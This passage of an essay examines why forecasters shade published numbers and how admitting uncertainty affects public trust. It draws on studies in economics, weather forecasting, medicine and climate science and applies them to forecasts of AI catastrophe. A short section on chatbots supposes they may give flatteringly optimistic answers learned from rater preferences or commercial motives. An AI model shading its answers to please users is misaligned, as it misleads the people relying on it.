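Fiona and George, the invented researchers who both told legislators 15%, adjusted their numbers away from what they believed to serve what they took to be the public good. Forecasters' personal interests, such as keeping a job, an audience or the respect of colleagues, can also change a published number, even when nobody sets out to deceive. Researchers have measured such pressures in economics, weather forecasting and medicine, where results arrive soon enough to compare with the forecasts, but most of the evidence for AI is testimony.

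### Rewards for standing out

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects forecasts of the American economy, holds an annual dinner for the forecaster who was most accurate the year before. The business press also writes about the winners and has little reason to draw attention to the least accurate forecasters.

Suppose that ten economists agree about next year's growth. They all think it has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. Whoever gets it right will win publicity worth $100,000, shared equally if several do. If all ten publish 2%, each can expect

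0.6 × $100,000 ÷ 10 = $6,000

An economist who switches to 3% will probably be wrong, but won't have to share the prize, and can expect

0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000

Others will follow until six economists say 2%, two say 1% and two say 3%. Each then expects $10,000, and nobody can gain by changing their forecast. A reader would think the economists disagreed about the economy, although all ten believe the same thing. Four of them have published a number they think is only 20% likely. The average of the ten forecasts is still 2%, which is everyone's honest estimate.

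*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) proved that if forecasters share the same information and only publicity counts, their forecasts spread across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they all accept. If employers also reward accuracy, the forecasts bunch together. The paper tested this with 1,197 growth forecasts published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed from it by 0.37 points.

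Better knowledge does not explain why the independents stood out. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period. Four beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but none did so in both periods.

Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect. Employer type explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the average, and self-employed forecasters may simply be more confident in unusual views.

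### Rewards for agreeing

Forecasters who want to seem well informed can have the opposite incentive. Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, and Julia, an economist, has private information pointing to 4%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know she combines public and private information, so they infer from her forecast that her private information pointed to 4%. If growth turns out to be 3%, as she expects, that information will look off by one percentage point.

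If Julia publishes 2.5% instead, her clients will conclude that her private information pointed to 3%, which she expects to look exactly right. She can therefore improve her reputation by moving her forecast towards what everyone already thought.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) makes this argument. The trick works only while clients expect honesty. Once they recognize it, Julia can convince them that her information points above or below the public expectation, but not how far, so her forecasts become vague instead of biased. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines the two incentives in one model. Forecasts bunch together when reputation matters more and spread out when winning does, and honest reporting is a "knife-edge case" in which the two balance. The paper also mentions a report in *The Economist*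 that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well, presumably because they had no reputations to protect.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people trying to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, but some of their other behaviour didn't fit it. If the main result carries over to AI forecasts, the pull towards consensus should be weakest on questions where nobody has a firm expectation, and stronger where the audience already has one.

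### Unequal blame for errors

People are more likely to remember a forecast that failed to warn them of rain than one that warned of rain that never came. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. Rain fell after only 5.5% of the 4,930 forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, while rain fell on 18.0% of occasions. The gap was wider in the warmer half of the year, when more people make outdoor plans, at 26.2% against 17.6%. Most forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the exaggeration was concentrated at low probabilities, where viewers might otherwise not have prepared for rain.

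One explanation is that forecasters exaggerate deliberately. The journalist Nate Silver thought weather forecasters did this with the chance of rain. In a magazine article that Curry (2012) reproduced in *The weatherman is not a moron*, he wrote that viewers "curse the weatherman" for unexpected rain but don't mind unexpected sunshine. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble", according to a passage from Silver's book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014).

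Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggested a more mundane cause. The channel's staff edited the description rather than the probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to match. The software seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly the same. Both explanations could be true, but the rainfall figures alone can't show that anyone published a number they didn't believe.

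*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 0.6 percentage points in the warmer months, down from 6.4 in the earlier study, but by 3.2 points in the colder months, up from 1.4.

They also found a clearer case of shading, in which the channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take this to mean it didn't know. But rain fell only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. Someone who gives a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe can expect the same misunderstanding.

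Even with no audience to please, a forecaster can sensibly lean towards early or late dates if errors in that direction do less harm. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes this kind of imbalance as a simpler explanation than strategic behaviour for the biases that researchers find in economic surveys. Suppose Eva, the invented forecaster whose median date for AGI was 2030, thinks that each year of warning too late does three times as much harm as each year of warning too early. To minimise the expected harm, she should name early 2028, the date by which she thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving. That would be a good date for planning, but readers who took it for her median would think she expected AGI about two years sooner than she does.

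### Kindness to the listener

Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, measured the gap between belief and report more directly. They telephoned doctors who had just referred cancer patients to hospices in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. About 20 questions later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on an estimate. In 300 cases the doctor was able to give the researchers a prognosis:

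| What the doctor would tell the patient | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 111 | 37% |
| No estimate | 68 | 23% |
| A longer time | 85 | 28% |
| A shorter time | 36 | 12% |

Doctors gave the researchers a median survival estimate of 75 days, but would have given patients a median of 90. The patients lived for a median of 26 days. Of the 64-day gap between what patients would have heard and what happened, about 15 days came from doctors shading their estimates for patients, and the other 49 came from honest error.

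Kindness is a natural explanation for the longer estimates, but Lamont and Christakis didn't ask the doctors for their reasons. Some doctors may have forgotten their earlier answer, and they may not do at the bedside what they said they would. The researchers suggest that the shorter estimates may come from experienced doctors who know they tend to be too hopeful and correct for it when they speak to patients. If so, some doctors who seemed to shade their estimates were trying to be accurate. Doctors who had less than 50% confidence in their own estimate had more than four times the odds of preferring silence to frankness, which suggests that doubt, as well as kindness, keeps forecasters quiet.

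### Fear of seeming alarmist

Scientists may also understate a danger because their profession admires restraint. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists do this because they fear a dramatic claim will make them look emotional or political, and so demand more evidence for it than for a mild one. One of their main examples is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists could not yet model it well. The omission was defensible and openly stated, but it made the headline range lower than what many of the scientists feared.

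Climate projections as a whole haven't consistently understated the danger. The same 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions, 14 matched the warming that followed. Erring on the side of least drama may therefore be a problem mainly where the science is immature and the worst outcomes are hard to model. The risk of losing control of AI fits that description better than global temperature does.

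### The market for confident voices

Journalists don't choose which experts to quote at random. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who gave probabilities for political and economic events over about two decades. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. Tetlock argues that audiences like clear stories told with certainty, and that people who see the world through one big idea tell such stories more readily than people who keep adding qualifications. Fame might also make experts overconfident, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, the forecasts the public hears can be worse than the average forecast, even if every expert is sincere.

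Laster and colleagues describe a related possibility, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis" after the desktop card index. Journalists who want a range of views will call the economist who always predicts a boom and the one who always predicts a crash. An economist with unusual views has to be right now and then to win under the newsletter's system, but journalists will call a permanent optimist or pessimist whether or not the forecasts come true. Forecasts of AI extinction are especially exposed to this incentive, because nobody would be left to reward a correct one.

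### Who gains from frightening or soothing forecasts of AI?

There is good evidence that AI companies use forecasts of powerful AI to raise money. In a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Critics often say that companies' warnings of catastrophe are also a form of advertising. They argue that a product that could end the world must be powerful, so the warnings attract investors and customers. But Anthropic's pitch was about ability and profit, so it doesn't show that forecasts of catastrophe bring in money, and some customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't make them.

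Another charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that Sacks made the charge again after Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading AI companies in November 2026. The motive is plausible, since a rich company can afford lawyers and inspections more easily than a small rival. But Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic and let the government block its riskier training. Even if the rules favoured Anthropic, that would be only weak evidence that Amodei's fears are invented.

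Reassurance can be profitable too. A company that persuades legislators that the danger is small may avoid costly rules, and Nvidia, whose head dismissed Hinton's estimate, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The following year, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules. These efforts show that they wanted to avoid such rules, but not that any of them privately expects a catastrophe.

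An employer's interests can bias a forecast. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would help the forecaster's employer. Ito couldn't tell whether the forecasters were deceiving others or themselves. Laster and colleagues looked for a similar bias in the growth forecasts they studied and found almost none, perhaps because few of the firms clearly stood to gain from forecasting growth too high or too low.

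Sacks's accusation that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate their fears in public is also hard to reconcile with the account of Coxon, who worked there and wrote that executives and senior researchers understate them. Both could be right about different people or occasions, but not about the same statement. Hubinger and other colleagues, who were in a position to know, supported Coxon's account.

Many of the people who warn about AI have acted against their financial interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, wants limits on AI development. Such choices are evidence of sincerity, because people rarely take these risks for a belief they don't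 hold, but a sincere person can still be badly wrong. Some incentives to warn also remain, since a former insider who does so can win attention, donations and a new career.

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that fear of AI is mainly a sales pitch. Many of the researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, although answering the questionnaire brought them no publicity and didn't help them sell a product.

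### Colleagues and careers

People who worry about AI also face pressure from each other. Krueger describes extinction as a taboo subject, and Leahy and Alfour complain about colleagues who stay silent. Both kinds of pressure push people to sound calmer, but Julia's reasoning applies to any consensus. A researcher in a group where everyone expects AGI by 2028 may hesitate to say 2045 for fear of seeming out of touch, but may say something closer to 2045 to sceptical officials.

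There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. The gap between Hinton's two numbers could reflect social pressure or only reasonable respect for other people's opinions. Either loyalty to their own side or honest disagreement could explain why the participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues hardly changed their minds.

A better test would be to ask staff at AI companies for a probability of catastrophe both anonymously and with their names published. Marinovic and colleagues discuss making this comparison with surveys of economists. Only named forecasters have a reputation to protect, so if Coxon is right, the anonymous probabilities should be higher.

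Even a survey with perfectly honest answers can mislead if unusual people choose to become forecasters. Suppose that 1,000 people study AI. One hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and the other 900 put it at 2%, so the average is 4.8%. Worried people have more reason to make a career of warning others, so suppose that 20% of them become public forecasters, compared with 1% of the rest. The public then hears from 20 worried forecasters and 9 unworried ones, whose average is

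(20 × 30% + 9 × 2%) ÷ 29 ≈ 21%

That is more than four times the average of the whole field, though nobody has misstated their beliefs. Selection can also work the other way. People who think that building AI is reckless are less likely to join an AI company and more likely to resign from one, as Coxon did, so the remaining staff seem less worried than the field as a whole. None of this shows which group is right. People who spend years on a question may be worried because they understand it better, or they may have taken it up because they were already worried.

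### Chatbots as commentators

People now also ask chatbots what AI will do to the world. In September 2026, PsyPost reported on a study that found chatbots more optimistic than people about AI's future. Companies that train chatbots may have a commercial motive to encourage this optimism, because they profit when users feel comfortable with AI. It could also arise unintentionally, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and if raters prefer encouraging answers, the chatbots will learn to give them. Chatbots might also be more optimistic because the evidence supports it, or because the public is too gloomy.

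The optimism doesn't extend to every question. The AI models in the AIRO project gave a higher probability of a catastrophe by 2050 than human experts did. But producing a reasoned probability is a different task from answering a user who wants to know whether the future will be good, so a chatbot's tone in conversation is a poor guide to the probability it would give if asked for one.

### What a motive can show

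A motive to shade makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast more likely to be true. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears an expert warn that it is. How much the listener should move depends on how often the expert would give that warning in each case:

| Expert | Would warn if AI is dangerous | Would warn if it isn't | Listener's new probability |
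|---|---|---|---|
| No motive to exaggerate | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Some motive | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| Would warn regardless | 90% | 90% | 20% |

In the first row, for example, the new probability is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. If an expert would give the warning whatever the facts, the warning is not evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 20%. Dropping to 5% because the expert would say that anyway is a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to a chip company that says there is nothing to fear.

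In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies predicted how fast AI would improve more accurately than superforecasters, who had less to gain. The company heads had a strong motive to exaggerate, and many people dismissed their forecasts as hype, but they also knew what their companies were building.

Listeners can correct for a forecaster's motive without knowing what it is if they have a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes. A viewer who had read Bickel and Kim could have treated The Weather Channel's 20% chance of precipitation as about 5% and its 60% as 60%. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no such record, so listeners can only guess at the correction. If they discount only the forecasters whose conclusions they dislike, they will add a bias of their own.

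## What do candour and reassurance do to public trust?

A listener who discounts a forecast because of who made it is deciding how much to trust the forecaster. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, distinguish the trust an audience gives from the trustworthiness of the speaker. People sometimes trust a forecaster who doesn't deserve it or distrust one who does.

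Suppose 100 people publish forecasts about AI and half of them are reliable. One town trusts 45 of the reliable forecasters and 40 of the unreliable ones. Another town trusts 35 of the reliable ones and 5 of the unreliable ones. The first town trusts more than twice as many forecasters, but only 53% of those it trusts are reliable, compared with 88% in the second. A style of speaking that makes anyone sound believable would make the public more like the first town. It is better to aim for trust that tracks reliability, even if some forecasters lose trust as a result.

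Few experiments measure what candour and reassurance do to public trust. Researchers typically show people a short text and ask them, minutes later, how trustworthy they find it on a scale of 1 to 7. A lower rating isn't always bad, since people who learn that a number is uncertain should trust it less. It would be worse if they also lost trust in the person who admitted the uncertainty, because forecasters would then have a reason to hide their doubts. The more careful studies therefore measure trust in the number and trust in its source separately.

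Many of these studies report their results as d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small. It means that a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

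### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group saw only that number, another saw it with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw it with a verbal caveat that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.

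The four online experiments together gave these effects, compared with saying nothing about uncertainty:

| How the text admitted uncertainty | Trust in the number (d) | Trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Words alone | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had too small an effect on trust in the source to distinguish from zero. Halving or doubling the range also made little difference, perhaps because readers didn't know how wide a range to expect. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty, so a forecaster who relies on that word technically admits doubt but doesn't convey it to readers.

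In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a live news story answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

These were all facts about the present or the past, and people might judge a forecast differently. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this in May 2020 with 2,309 people in the UK (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Some read the number of daily Covid deaths in the past week, and others read a forecast for the coming week of 591 a day (range 371 to 1,081). Adding a range to either figure didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it. Saying only that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust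 in the number (d = 0.25) but not in the people who produced it. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, the vague wording did reduce trust in the people who produced the number, though by only 0.12 of a point on the seven-point scale.

Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea-level rise over 100 years (Stanford, 2019). Some read only that the sea would rise about four feet. Others also read that it could rise by as little as one foot or as much as seven, and the share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group. Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had seen only the four-foot estimate.

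Howe suggested that scientists might concentrate on uncertainty that has clear limits. That advice would suit AI forecasters poorly, because most of their uncertainty, like that about the storm surge, has no clear limits. When Hinton says that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, he is telling listeners that he can't put reliable limits on the risk. Listeners might trust him more if he left this out, but they would then have too much confidence in his number.

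*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports three experiments, with 6,489 participants in all, in which people trusted a health claim less, and relied on it less in their decisions, if they read that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. People who read that the evidence was of high quality did not differ significantly from those who read nothing about its quality. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. A forecaster who gives a p(doom) without explaining that it is a personal judgement benefits from that assumption.

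Reporting disagreement between experts can also lower credibility. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting that experts disagreed slightly lowered it (d = −0.12). Fiona's most candid testimony, which sets her unprovable 30% beside her colleagues' 2%, includes both disagreement and doubt without clear limits, so it will probably make her slightly less credible. Some of that loss is warranted, since legislators ought to have less confidence in the 30% after hearing about the 2%.

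Expressing uncertainty seems to have almost no average effect on trust in the speaker. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 had found none individually. But most of the experiments used invented speakers, so participants had no history with them. People who hear Amodei or Hinton may already have an opinion of the speaker, and admitting doubt could confirm or undermine it.

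An average of zero can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one reason for the split: admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in evidence that fitted their beliefs but raised their trust in evidence that contradicted them. If that applies to AI, admitting her doubts would help Fiona with legislators who think the danger is imaginary but disappoint campaigners who already agree with her. A forecaster surrounded by allies could easily overestimate how much candour reduces public trust.

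Kerr, Schneider and colleagues found something similar when they compared whole messages. They rewrote texts promoting Covid vaccines and a new nuclear power station into balanced versions that included risks, doubts and the quality of the evidence. Among 1,959 British adults who read about vaccines, the original and balanced versions produced about equal trust and equal willingness to get vaccinated. Among 1,034 who read about nuclear power, trust in the balanced version and in its producers was slightly higher (d = 0.17 and 0.20). In both experiments, any gain in trust came from people who began with neutral or negative views.

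People who read the one-sided text about nuclear power were more likely to support building the power station, even though they trusted the text less. This gives some support to the view that softening the truth, or telling only part of it, can achieve more than candour. But the experiment ended straight after people read the text, so it doesn't show whether they would have listened to the source's next message.

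### Do failed warnings cost trust?

In September, Christiano forecast a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control within three years. If that number is well calibrated, the three years will probably pass without a catastrophe, and many people will say he was wrong. Anyone who warns about a rare but very harmful event has the same problem.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, recreated it in a laboratory. Psychology students played the manager of a company that salts roads before icy nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freezing night brought a penalty of $5,000. It therefore made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, although most such nights would stay above freezing. A computer aid advised the students, and the researchers varied how high the chance had to be before it recommended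 salting. There were 60 nights, and the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of them:

| Aid recommends salt when the chance is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

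Under the cheapest policy, almost two in three warnings are false alarms. An adviser who warned only when the chance of freezing reached 40%, to protect their reputation, would give fewer false alarms but miss most of the freezing nights.

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions than those whose aid used the 20% rule. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that there were 354 participants and that LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly below 64% brought no significant improvement. Showing students the probability of freezing alongside the advice helped more than reducing false alarms. A student who sees "30% chance of freezing" knows why the aid recommended salt and can see that a mild night doesn't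 prove it wrong.

Records of real disasters also suggest that false alarms do harm. In 2008 about three quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways that the analysis missed, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than an experiment would be. A separate study of how residents respond to warnings found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted what people did when they heard a warning, but not how high they thought the rate was. Perhaps people learn to ignore warnings without keeping count, or perhaps some other feature of those counties explains their behaviour.

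The town of Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam whose evacuation sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor used to drive to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". A siren can only signal that everyone should leave, not that there is a 15% chance of danger, so it looks like a mistake whenever nothing happens. The poster that said AI will kill us all would look just as mistaken if that didn't happen.

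Numbers also help protect forecasters' credibility when an event they called unlikely happens. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), told people about predictions of geological hazards and then told them that an "unlikely" event had happened. Forecasters who had given a number lost less credibility than those who had only used the word, and a range worked about as well as a single figure. Listeners may take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen, whereas 20% plainly allows for it. If a serious AI accident happened, a company that had called it "unlikely" would therefore lose more credibility than one that had said 20%.

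Confident reassurance is also riskier than it looks at the time. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government announcement about a new Covid vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would let the government lift its restrictions. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that some things were still unknown, and that restrictions might be lifted. Both groups then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

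The two groups had trusted the official equally before the bad news. Afterwards both trusted the official less, but those who had heard the confident version lost more trust and ended up with less of it (d = 0.34). The cautious official kept more trust despite also being wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. The two announcements differed in both their promises and their numbers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the range. Batteux and colleagues also cite research on investments in which people didn't withdraw their money even though they lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty. In their own experiment, trust in the official and willingness to take the vaccine fell together.

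Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar result with 800 people in *When evidence changes*. An invented health authority announced that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and later evidence overturned the claim. The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think officials lost the public's trust on a large scale during the pandemic when they overstated their confidence and the evidence then changed.

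Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, better isolated the effect of giving a range. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in the UK the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, with or without a range, and then an update at the bad end of that range. After the update, people who had seen the range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the single number. But the two groups hardly differed in how effective they thought it was, and the results for safety weren't quite significant. The study didn't measure trust in whoever announced the estimates.

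These experiments suggest how AI 2027 might affect its authors' reputation if its forecast for 2027 doesn't come true. Alexander cautioned at the launch that progress would probably be slower, which should protect the authors' reputation among readers who saw the caution. Everyone in the experiments' cautious group read the caution, but many newspaper readers saw only the year, so to them the authors would look like the confident official. Readers who did see Alexander's caution would also have to remember it for years, while the participants had to remember theirs for only a few minutes.

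### What happens when people discover shading?

Forecasters who turn out to be wrong can defend themselves by pointing to the probability they stated, but only if they believed it. Two well-known cases show what can happen when they didn't.

During 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading expert on infectious diseases, raised his public estimate of the threshold for herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a virus stops spreading. Early in the pandemic he tended to say 60% to 70% of the population, by the autumn 70% to 75%, and in December up to 85%. In an interview published by *The New York Times* on 24 December, he acknowledged that he had been raising the number deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because of polls on vaccination. When polls showed that only about half of Americans were willing to be vaccinated, he had said 70% to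 75%. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he had thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He put the real range at 70% to 90%, but added, "I'm not going to say 90 percent," because he feared it would discourage people.

This was at least partly shading, since Fauci chose his number for its effect on the public. It was milder than Fiona's, because the figures he gave mostly fell within the range he thought possible. Senator Marco Rubio accused Fauci of distorting the figure and said people like him believed the public had to be tricked into doing the right thing. Fauci's admission also defeated much of the shading's purpose, because anyone who read it learned that the threshold could be 90%.

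The case shows that a respected scientist can shade a number for kind reasons and that opponents will use the admission against him, but not how much trust he lost as a result. Polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, found that the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci fell from 77% in April 2020 to 48% in September, months before the interview. President Trump had attacked him during that time, and critics also blamed him for having advised against masks in March. A later fall in trust could therefore have had causes other than the admission. We also can't know whether he would have lost trust by saying 90% from the beginning.

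Officials may have played down the risk of an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, shortly before one struck in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the town for months, and a local technician had alarmed people by predicting a big one. On 31 March the government sent members of its commission on major risks to a meeting there. In a phone call the day before, which investigators had recorded, the head of the Civil Protection Department described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists considered the situation favourable because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject that reasoning, and the minutes of the meeting record the more careful view that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. Early on 6 April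 an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Relatives of some of the dead testified that their families had usually gone outside after a tremor, as older generations had taught them, but had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had misinformed people about the risk, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

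If the relatives were right, the reassurance did harm because people trusted it, and greater trust in the officials would have made matters worse. A frank forecast would not have been especially frightening, because tremors like these usually raise the chance of a major earthquake in the following days to a few per cent at most. That would be too low to justify evacuating a town, but high enough for some families to sleep in their cars.

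The case is weaker evidence about how people react to discovering that a forecast was shaded than its fame suggests. De Bernardinis may have believed what he said, in which case he was badly informed, not insincere. The trials decided who was criminally responsible and didn't measure how public trust in seismologists changed. More than 5,000 people had signed an open letter against the prosecution in 2010, and after the 2012 verdict many scientists warned that it would make experts keep quiet. That would also harm the public, but a survey of trust wouldn't detect it.

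Surveys of people who feel misled rely on their own explanations for their opinions, which may be wrong. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, 61% felt important information had been missing, such as the uncertainties and the possible harms, and 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. But someone who already disliked vaccines might blame the government afterwards. The survey also left out everyone whom the same messages had persuaded.

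### What is known about AI forecasts?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about a catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern.

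That answers the objection for individual opinions, but legislatures and newspapers have limited time, so discussion of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, and the researchers measured worry, not trust in the people who issued the warnings.

The dates in AI forecasts may matter less to the public than forecasters expect. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that experts expected AI to transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The dates had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear, or on their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income. Participants may have doubted the earlier dates, or may not have connected a date with their own lives. Either way, a forecaster who moves a date by a few years to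 calm or alarm people could sacrifice sincerity for very little effect.

Public trust in AI companies is already low. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in April 2025, found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 56% of the experts thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. If experts have been reassuring people, they haven't convinced most of the public that AI will benefit the country.

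In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans rated AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mostly because they worried about the unintended consequences of AI research. This worry may help a researcher who warns about such consequences, or it may lead people to ask why the researcher works on AI at all, which is the problem Hubinger faces.

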